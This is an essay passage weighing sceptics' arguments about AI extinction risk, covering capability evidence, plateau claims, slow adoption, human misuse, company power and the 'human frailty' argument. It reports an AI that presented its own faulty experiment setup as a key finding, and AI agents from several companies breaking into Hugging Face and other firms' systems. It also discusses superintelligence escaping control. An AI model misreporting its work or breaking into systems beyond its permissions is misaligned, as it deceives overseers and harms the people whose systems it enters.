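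Marcus has made a related case for years by collecting simple blunders. CITP Blog's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell from the time of earlier chatbots, includes an example. A person asks a chatbot to play rock-paper-scissors and to go first. It picks rock, the person picks paper, and so on for several rounds. When the person asks how they keep winning, the chatbot suggests that they must be good at reading robot minds, missing that it always revealed its choice first.

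Bender is right about the word, and much bad reporting would disappear if journalists named the particular system they meant. But her account of language models doesn't easily explain what happened in mathematics in 2026. Proofs are a good test of the idea that readers supply the meaning, because they can be checked without a human reader. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a step doesn't follow from the ones before it, the check fails, however convincing the proof sounds.

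In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind particle physics. The written version is 1,147 pages long. Later that month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose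 ran past 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to read, but that the Lean code passed the computer's check within hours. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this, in a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Critics hurt themselves by continuing to treat AI as a parlour trick. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complains that much of the political left has persuaded itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. These attitudes are difficult to combine, because a product that doesn't work would not be much of a threat to anybody's job.

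Marcus's point about reliability has held up better. In November 2026, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and all four variants, and the weakest models did far worse.

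The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because it started only from questions that some model had already got wrong. Problems of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still miscount mugs, so skill at mathematics doesn't show that a model can do easy visual tasks.

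Advertisements for AI seldom mention this unevenness. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that the model could handle tedious tasks like filling out online forms and updating customer records. According to the company's own figures, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

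Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's progress, tested that by trying to hand its own work over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff marked the results against the standard they expect of an employee, with 100% meaning Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. In October the two top scorers, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

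Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a graph too cluttered to read. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task is clear, than at work that needs judgement.

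Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, and an insurance office might get different results. Still, this is better evidence about jobs than most benchmarks, because the people marking the work were themselves affected by the results.

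In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, with important gaps that are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. So the sceptics are right that AGI, as most people understand it, has not arrived, but they are wrong if they mean that the abilities are an illusion.

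### Whether progress is levelling off

The claim that the current method will reach a limit matters more to the dispute over extinction. LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He thinks a system would have to learn that from video and other sensory data, and his company is trying to build one. Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples and poorly on unfamiliar ones. If he is right, more training data will delay these failures without fixing their cause.

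LeCun has also made part of his case with arithmetic. Suppose a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each step of a task, its errors are independent, and it can never recover from one. Its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is (1 − *e*)^*n*. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 74% chance of getting through ten steps and only a 5% chance of getting through a hundred. On these assumptions, a model will almost always fail at long tasks unless its error rate is close to zero.

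The formula is correct, but its assumption that errors are permanent no longer holds. An agent that writes a program can run it, see that it crashes and try again. METR's measurements suggest that this works. By April 2026, AI could succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person three hours, and such tasks involve far more than a hundred steps.

Test scores don't show a plateau either. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level maths problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Latent Space reports that it also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The second result counts more heavily against Marcus, because the games' designers wanted to test how well a system learns something new. However, a test on which models score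 98% can no longer show whether they are still improving, so researchers now have to look at open problems and real work instead.

Sceptics can reply that all these tasks have answers that a computer can check. During training, a company can let a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed. This is harder to do with a business strategy or a research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. In today's most plausible version of the plateau argument, AI may become superhuman at mathematics but will still struggle with the planning and judgement needed to run a company or take over a country.

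AI agents' scores on messy, open-ended work are low but rising, whereas they should have stalled if the chasm were permanent. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with a partner, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in architecture, animation, data analysis and other fields. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Later leaders reached 4.2%, 8.3% and then 15.8%, in less than a year.

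Those figures also show why people misjudge this kind of progress. Todd admits that he was slow to see that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A score that rises from 2.5% to 4.2% still looks stuck near zero, but two more doublings would take it to about 17%, though nobody can be sure that they will come.

The freelance projects also show how easily AI can look better than it is. For one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace the human judges rated the newest models two to three times too highly. Sceptics have good reason to distrust any score an AI gives to open-ended work.

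Forecasting is a useful case in between, because events settle the answers, but only after weeks or months. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in a large forecasting tournament, including first place (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

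Why has progress continued? In March 2025 Todd named four things that were driving it:

- pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks
- test-time compute, which means letting the model think for longer before it answers
- agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps

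He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. LeCun could still be partly right, because pretraining on text could level off, as he expects, while companies make progress with the other three methods or with something new. The danger depends on whether AI keeps getting more capable, by whatever method.

As of November 2026, the evidence doesn't suggest that AI progress has plateaued, though it can't rule out a plateau starting next year. Growth that will flatten often looks the same beforehand as growth that won't, and money, chips and electricity are all finite. But people have predicted a plateau for several years, and those who still expect one need to explain why it would come before AI becomes dangerous when it hasn't come yet.

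### Slow effects on work and growth

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this but still think most talk of AI is mistaken. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people adopt and control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to both utopians and doomsayers treating AI as something like a separate species.

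Electricity shows why a powerful technology can take decades to have its full effect. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the whole factory. That required new buildings, new skills and new management habits, which a better motor would not have brought about much sooner.

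In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, now joined by Rishi Bommasani, launched a research organisation called STABL and repeated their argument that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where people who believe in superintelligence predict that it will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials and ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

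Kapoor and colleagues think that few people believe both that AI is very powerful and that bottlenecks matter. Many heads of AI companies believe in the power and ignore the bottlenecks. More surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Other people understand the bottlenecks well but use them to protect existing professions and institutions from any change, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want those institutions reformed, and they call for a broad set of defences against AI's risks. They consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these.

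The economic figures so far fit the sceptics' view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, with growth at the low end of the range for the previous two years. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%. That was a weak month for hiring, but far from mass unemployment. If AI were already doing a large part of people's work, its effect on productivity should be clearer.

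AI revenue has grown enormously over the same period, but it is still too small relative to the economy to contradict this. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July would be about a third of one per cent of America's roughly $30 trillion economy, even if all their customers were American. A company can multiply its sales several times before economists can see the growth in national statistics.

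Epoch's test suggests another explanation for the lag. Work that is 65% right saves little labour, because somebody still has to find and repair every mistake, while work that reliably meets the full standard saves nearly all of it. One task reached that standard during Epoch's project. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. If many tasks reach the standard at about the same time, a long period with hardly any economic effect could end abruptly, so the small effects measured in 2026 are weak evidence about 2028.

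The normal technology view also has a gap that matters for the case for a pause, because its bottlenecks would not slow the feedback that alarms Hubinger. Those bottlenecks are in hospitals, courts, schools and ordinary companies, where regulations, habits and professional caution delay adoption. The feedback would happen inside an AI company, where staff are keen to use each new model the day it is ready and no regulator has to approve a better training method.

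Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI research is itself open-ended work and that AI agents can't yet do it. They take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat their tests with better models, so they have said what would change their minds. But their answer depends on the chasm, because the bottlenecks in the rest of society would not help if it closed.

### Company values and earnings

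The claim about investors has little to do with what AI can do. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think-tank CFG, finds real technical breakthroughs alongside features of a bubble, such as inflated valuations and "AI washing" (selling ordinary products as AI).

Anthropic is an example of how much growth investors are assuming. In September 2026 it had revenue of around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, so a valuation of $2 trillion would be about 31 times its yearly revenue. If Anthropic one day kept a third of its revenue as profit, an excellent margin, and investors valued it at 20 times its profit, a fairly ordinary multiple, it would need revenue of $300 billion a year to be worth $2 trillion. That is more than four times what it had in September 2026.

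That is a lot, but it isn't absurd for a business growing this quickly. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company's revenue at only $38 billion a year in September 2026. But Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of 2026 may have been too high. High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit, because AI companies spend a great deal on chips and electricity. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading in November, which shows that buyers were eager, as they would be in either a bubble or a boom that turned out to be justified.

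### What overhype would mean for extinction

A lasting plateau would remove most of the danger that advocates of a pause fear, because MIRI's argument depends on AI becoming much more capable than people. Terrorists could still misuse existing systems, but people would have time to understand those systems and defend against them. Even a twenty-year plateau would achieve much of what a pause is meant to achieve, without a treaty.

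But the plateau would remove Irving's worry only if it came before AI became better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning. Being unsure whether progress will continue is also much less reassuring than being confident that it will stop. Someone who thinks a plateau is as likely as not should only halve their estimate of the danger.

Slow adoption would delay or reduce the danger. MIRI expects people to connect AI to almost everything because it is useful, but cautious hospitals, banks and armies would do so later and with more safeguards. That would leave a hostile system with less to seize and give people longer to build defences. However, an AI company could have a very capable system years before the rest of society adopts anything like it, and that system could break into others' computers without being adopted first, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

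A crash in AI shares would do little to settle whether AI is overhyped. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, investors lost fortunes and many internet companies closed, but the internet kept spreading. A crash today could slow AI down, because companies would have less money for chips. Companies short of cash could also cut their safety teams first.

The failures of today's systems are mainly evidence about how soon a dangerous one might arrive. An AI that mistakes its own faulty set-up for a discovery is not ready to run a laboratory without supervision, and people who expect superintelligence within a year or two must believe such faults will disappear very quickly. Fable's jump of 17 points in about a month makes that easier to believe than it was in the summer.

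## The case that people are the greater danger

AI could do enormous harm without having goals of its own, because some of the people who use it have terrible goals. The claim that people are the greater danger could mean that people, such as terrorists with chatbots, will do more harm with AI than AI will do by itself. It could also mean that the danger lies in the people who own and command AI, such as the heads of AI companies. Or it could mean that other dangers people create, such as climate change and conventional or nuclear war, matter more than AI. Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A general, for example, might worry about terrorists using AI and still trust the companies completely.

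### Rogue humans

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction drew an objection the same month from Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that whatever harm a rogue AI might be capable of, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it, and much earlier. (Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at the AI group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan went on to develop the normal technology view.)

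AI will probably be able to help a person release a deadly virus before it could release one on its own. To act alone, an AI would need the skill to design the virus, a reason to release it, freedom from supervision and some way to get the laboratory work done. A person who wants to release a virus already has the reason and can do the physical work, so they need only the skill from AI.

The case that people are the more likely danger depends on motive. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* that the biggest problem is "human alignment". Many people in history have wanted to kill enormous numbers of others, while nobody has yet seen a computer that wants to kill everyone. Huemer thinks humanity is lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make. He expects that if a cheap, widely available technology could wipe out the species, somebody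 would use it.

The danger depends partly on how many people have access to such a weapon. If *n* people have access and each independently has a chance *p* of using it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose *p* is one in ten million. The chance that someone uses the weapon is then 0.01% with a thousand people, about 10% with a million, and nearly 100% with a hundred million. The one in ten million is invented, but for any small *p*, a weapon becomes much more dangerous when many more people can get it, even if they are no more likely to use it than the people who had it before.

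Huemer's example is the terrorist group ISIS, which he says would "in a second" use a technology that killed all the world's Jews. That is evidence of genocidal intent, but ISIS wanted to rule the survivors. People who want everyone dead, including themselves, are much rarer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer, since it hoped to bring on an apocalypse. It had money and trained chemists, yet its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed fewer than twenty people, and its attempt to spread anthrax killed nobody. Better technical advice might have made both attacks deadlier.

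Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI could provide that advice. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers easily turned an AI system built to find medicines into one that generated thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Similar methods might produce germs that spread more easily and resist treatment, and a contagious disease, unlike a chemical weapon, can spread beyond the people first exposed. Language models could explain the work step by step to people who would otherwise need years of training, and laboratories can make genes to order more and more cheaply.

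Someone who has designed a weapon is still far from being able to build it, and further still from causing extinction. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, cites their finding that all three would require human action, and concludes that people should worry about "the humans, not the machines". RAND did not rule out extinction, but it also found that anyone who tried to cause it would have to overcome "significant constraints". Those constraints protect humanity from rogue humans as well as rogue machines, so the study gives only limited support to Hiltzik's conclusion.

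In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) considers misuse a much higher risk than an AI that turns on humanity, and expects people to fight back with equally powerful AI. This is plausible for computer security. Gyges (2026) points out in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous* that an AI that can find a mistake in a program can also help to fix it, after which nobody can exploit it. The argument is less reassuring about disease, because even if AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread.

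Lazar and his co-authors are probably right that people will use AI to do serious harm before AI does comparable harm by itself. But it doesn't follow that people with AI are more likely to cause extinction. Most attackers want something that requires survivors, such as money, territory or converts. A misaligned superintelligence might have no such reason to leave anyone alive. It would also be more capable than the AI that helped the attackers, because AI needs more capability to do such harm by itself than to help people do it.

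### The people in charge

Gebru thinks the main danger comes from the people who run AI companies. In her interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she says the industry's warnings contain a coded message that there will be a utopia if "the good guys" control AI and an apocalypse if they don't. A listener who believes this will want to hand control to the people giving the warning.

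Ball agrees that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people cannot understand, and have combined it with a belief that technical progress is practically a law of nature. He would rather challenge this picture than argue about whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. The picture suits the companies, because they don't have to justify their decisions if people think progress is inevitable.

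Lazar and his co-authors similarly think the greatest risks have historically come from people who used technology to accumulate power and wealth. They distrust executives who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

The companies' recent behaviour partly fits this account. Gebru told Democracy Now! that their leaders lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that two days earlier, executives including Musk and Amodei went to the White House to sign voluntary safety standards with President Trump. However, Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei had asked the UN Security Council the previous week for international standards. Executives who wanted only to avoid regulation would not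 usually ask for that, though Gebru would answer that the companies hope to write the rules themselves.

Gyges is more specific about what the owners of AI could do with it. A government that wanted to listen to every telephone call once had to pay people to do it. AI can now do most of that work cheaply, and governments are among the AI companies' most important customers. Gyges also accuses the companies of promoting the idea of an arms race with China, which could bring them defence contracts.

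The surveillance example suggests a more serious danger than the one Gyges draws from it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders, leak documents or change sides. If AI could do their work, a ruler would need far fewer of them, and a revolt might become impossible. A permanent world dictatorship is an existential risk by the usual definition, even if nobody dies. Someone who fears the owners of AI more than AI itself may therefore also be worried about an existential risk, one that gets worse if AI does exactly what it is told.

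This is an important gap in any plan that aims only to make AI obedient. Dale and Saad go further in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They think, based on how people have treated one another so far, that an AI that faithfully served people's wishes "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". "Just as easily" seems too strong, since most people prefer to stay alive and an AI that respected this would at least not exterminate them. But people with ordinary preferences have kept slaves, and an obedient AI would have helped them do it.

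Gebru's argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss the danger of misalignment, because a warning can benefit executives and still be true. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told Democracy Now! that there is "a bunch of reason to be cynical" about the heads of AI companies, but that he thinks they sincerely fear losing control of the technology. If they are as greedy as Gebru believes, their greed is also a reason to doubt that they will take enough care with a system that could get out of control.

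### Older dangers

Gebru also told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he was so worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

Musk judged dangers by whether they could kill everyone, and Gebru by whether they are already hurting people and will certainly hurt more. Both measures are reasonable, and how AI compares with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change depends greatly on which one people choose.

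Lazar and his co-authors think urgency should count as well as importance. In 2023 they argued that if the people who signed the extinction statement thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Otherwise, they said, the danger was some way off and would probably require a scientific advance that nobody could predict, so more urgent problems should come first, such as the pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change.

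It was a good question to put to the executives, who had signed the statement and kept building. But a third answer is possible: today's systems won't kill everyone, but those the same companies build in five or ten years might. Hubinger and Hinton now say roughly this. A danger ten years away is already urgent if the defences will take ten years to build. The other reason given for waiting, that nobody could foresee the necessary advance, is also weaker now than in 2023, because AI has improved so much since then without any obvious break from earlier methods.

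People can believe that humanity's older failings matter more than AI without believing AI is harmless. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, blames the super-rich for ruining the planet and calls AI a new tool that will help them finish. But he also thinks a superintelligence would probably care no more about people than people do about ants, which is close to MIRI's view.

The older dangers are hard to separate from AI. Huemer warns that if armies put weapons under AI control, a computer error might start a war. He also thinks that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it, for instance by finding a cure for a pandemic or helping to build a defence against asteroids. If he is right, people who fear the older dangers most have a reason to want AI sooner. But he gives no figures for either possibility, and AI that can design cures may also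 help someone design diseases.

### The human frailty argument, step by step

So far the sceptics' claims have been about which danger is greater. The human frailty argument adds a conclusion about what to work on. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it from critics' interviews and articles, in a paper that first appeared in 2025 and came out in a journal in 2026. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for instance, blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" about AI. The paper does not attribute the whole argument to any one critic. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, so readers may want to check that the reconstruction is fair.

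By human frailties, the authors mean limits that people have simply because they are people. Some are physical, such as slowness. Others are mental, such as ignorance and bias, or moral, such as selfishness and recklessness. Groups have frailties too, and any of these can affect how people design, use or regulate AI. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
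2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on them. Step 3 follows from the two before it, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the other four steps.

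Is human failing really necessary for every route to disaster? It depends on what counts as a failing:

| Route to disaster | What went wrong among people |
|---|---|
| A terrorist group designs a virus with AI and releases it | Malice, and carelessness by whoever gave the group access |
| A company cuts its safety tests to beat a rival and loses control of its AI | Recklessness |
| A careful company uses the best known safety methods, and they fail on a more capable AI | Ignorance that nobody could have remedied in time |
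| Researchers who don't know each other publish harmless results that are dangerous in combination | Nobody looked at the results together |
| Firms and governments hand work to AI, one sensible decision at a time, until people have no influence | Failure to coordinate |

The terrorists and the reckless company fit the argument well. Swoboda and colleagues use the unconnected researchers as a counterexample, since none of them behaves badly. They add that AI might make some of the advances itself, in which case nobody would have made the crucial mistake directly.

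The gradual loss of influence is a harder case, because it could happen without anyone being wicked or even unusually foolish. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises the question of how anyone could stop competing firms and countries from using AI wherever it does a job better. A company that refused to replace its accountants with a cheaper and more accurate program might go bankrupt. Preventing such replacement across a whole economy could take more coordination than preventing the development of the AI.

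A defender of the argument can reply that ignorance, failing to coordinate and neglecting to look at other people's results are all human failings. But if everything that people don't know or don't manage to agree on counts as a failing, then every accident with any technology is due to human failing. The claim that failing is always necessary then becomes true by definition, and it helps an investigator no more than the claim that every plane crash is due to gravity.

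The wide definition also undermines the conclusion. The careful company's failing was that it did not know how to control a more capable AI. The remedy is research on how to control one, which the argument is supposed to make unnecessary.

Step 2 has a different problem. If a disaster needs two things, people can prevent it by removing whichever is easier to remove. If the argument is right, an AI disaster needs human failing, but it also needs a sufficiently capable AI, so people could reduce the risk by not building one, as advocates of a pause propose. The sceptics would have to show that human failings are easier to remove.

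People have been trying to curb recklessness and greed for several thousand years, with limited success. Swoboda and colleagues mention researchers who doubt that people, with their physical and mental limits, could ever monitor a very capable AI well enough. They also observe that Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, a plan that relies on people to recognise and correct their mistakes needs a large margin for error.

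Few would dispute step 4. Better supervision of laboratories and honest regulators would be worth having even if AI had never existed.

Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. The need to work on one problem is rarely a reason to neglect another. Operators' mistakes and the reactor's design both contributed to the Chernobyl disaster, and nobody concluded that better training made it pointless to improve reactors. The sceptics would need to show that humanity lacks the resources to work on both problems, and Swoboda and colleagues say nobody has substantiated this. To decide which failings matter most, people would also have to study the disasters those failings could lead to, including the ones that sound like science fiction.

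These objections don't defeat a more modest version of the case, which is that most of the effort should go into reducing misuse, carelessness and bad incentives, because these problems are familiar and people know something about how to deal with them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that attending to ordinary human limitations would reduce many serious risks from AI.

### Who has to answer for it

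The sceptics' argument about responsibility is a better reply than their argument about resources. If people caused a harm, someone has to answer for it, and a court can fine a company such as OpenAI but can't do much to a program. Talk of "rogue AI" can make the company sound like the victim of its own product. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Melanie Mitchell objected to the story of agents that escape from their cages and scheme together, and wrote that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Hiltzik adds that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack.

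Blaming people also directs attention to legal tools that already exist. Gyges wants the law to make AI companies watch what their systems are doing, as it does with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. Gebru wants the companies to be liable under existing laws. Nobody has to solve the alignment problem or agree on a probability of extinction before using these tools, whereas a worldwide treaty could take years to negotiate.

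Huemer describes a case that shows both the value and the limits of this approach. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her six seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a person until it was too late, perhaps because of the bicycle. The human backup operator in the car was not watching the road. Prosecutors charged the operator, not the company, so the people with the most power do not always get the blame. Even with a more attentive operator, somebody still had to teach the software to recognise a person with a bicycle.

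Liability has another limit, which matters more for extinction. It makes companies pay after they cause harm, and the prospect of paying makes them careful. But a company that destroyed a city could not pay for the damage, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. For dangers of that size, regulators have to act beforehand, as they do when they inspect a nuclear power station before it starts up. A sceptic who wants AI companies supervised like power stations therefore partly agrees with PauseAI, which wants an agency to approve large training runs.

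Gyges thinks the companies have largely learned their lesson, because no big incident followed the one in July. But Democracy Now! reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into other companies' systems by late September. If four rival companies made similar mistakes, the cause is unlikely to be one careless team.

### Where the sides agree

Advocates of a pause blame people too. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), David Krueger, who founded the non-profit Evitable and wants moratoriums on AI development, called the break-ins "what we should expect to happen with the way that we're building AI". Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology blames part of the risk on companies and countries that race for supremacy instead of building guardrails, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares also point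 to human failings. In a chapter quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, they use Chernobyl and the Titanic to argue that people struggle to believe in an "unthinkable" disaster even after it has begun.

Mitchell and Krueger both hold the builders responsible for what happened at Hugging Face, but they differ over whether better builders would be enough. If engineers already know how to test and contain such systems, the remedy is to make them do it. Krueger says "we just don't know how to build it safely". If that is right, even conscientious engineers will fail, and inspectors will have no known good practice to enforce.

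The two sides also agree about misuse. Safety advocates have long counted it as a route to extinction, and Hinton has warned about malicious political leaders as well as machines with goals of their own. In 2016 Eric Schmidt dismissed the danger of extinction because he thought people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it. Lazar and his co-authors asked whether there is a democratic majority anywhere for creating "god-like AI". The Statement on Superintelligence later made strong public support one of its two conditions for lifting a ban.

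In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect the two sides' worries by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, when a superintelligence escapes control and humanity dies out or never recovers. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most of these disruptions are harms that critics of the industry already study, such as manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses.

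Suppose fake videos have led a country's people to distrust every public announcement, repeated hacking has made its banks and hospitals unreliable, and mass unemployment has emptied its treasury. A pandemic that the country would have survived ten years earlier might then overwhelm it. No single AI system would have caused the collapse, and none would have needed to be superintelligent.

Hinton said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that they might become so if enough of them built up and made one another worse, but she does not estimate how likely this is. The hardest part to believe is that the resulting collapse would be permanent. Countries have recovered from famine, civil war and the loss of most of their institutions, usually with help or trade from better-off places, so to be permanent, an accumulative catastrophe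 would have to weaken nearly every country at once. It would also be more likely to ruin civilisation than to kill everyone.

Still, the distinction matters for how people divide their efforts. If harms can accumulate in this way, work on surveillance or false information also reduces an existential risk, and the two camps have less reason to compete for money and attention than they generally think.

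## The case that talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Many critics of the industry are sure that concern about extinction takes money and attention away from people AI already hurts. Whether it does is a question of fact. In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction, the editors of *Nature* made the complaint in a headline, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes their concluding call for "serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them". The reply appeals to a rule of risk management that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That rule is a good reason to study extinction, but it doesn't determine how much of a limited budget to spend on it.

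### The harms and how people might neglect them

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home for a theft he did not commit, because a face-recognition program had matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry picture from a shop's security camera. Gebru had already helped to show why such programs might fail. In 2018 she and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs of their faces. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

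Language models have biases too. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru blames the internet text that companies train them on, which she says "represents hegemonic views". Other critics worry about deepfake pornography, weapons that choose their own targets, and the people who do the industry's worst jobs. A contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and child abuse, so that a model could learn to avoid such material. Leigh Phillips, who thinks the danger of extinction is real, also mentions surveillance and data theft when he summarises his opponents' case in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

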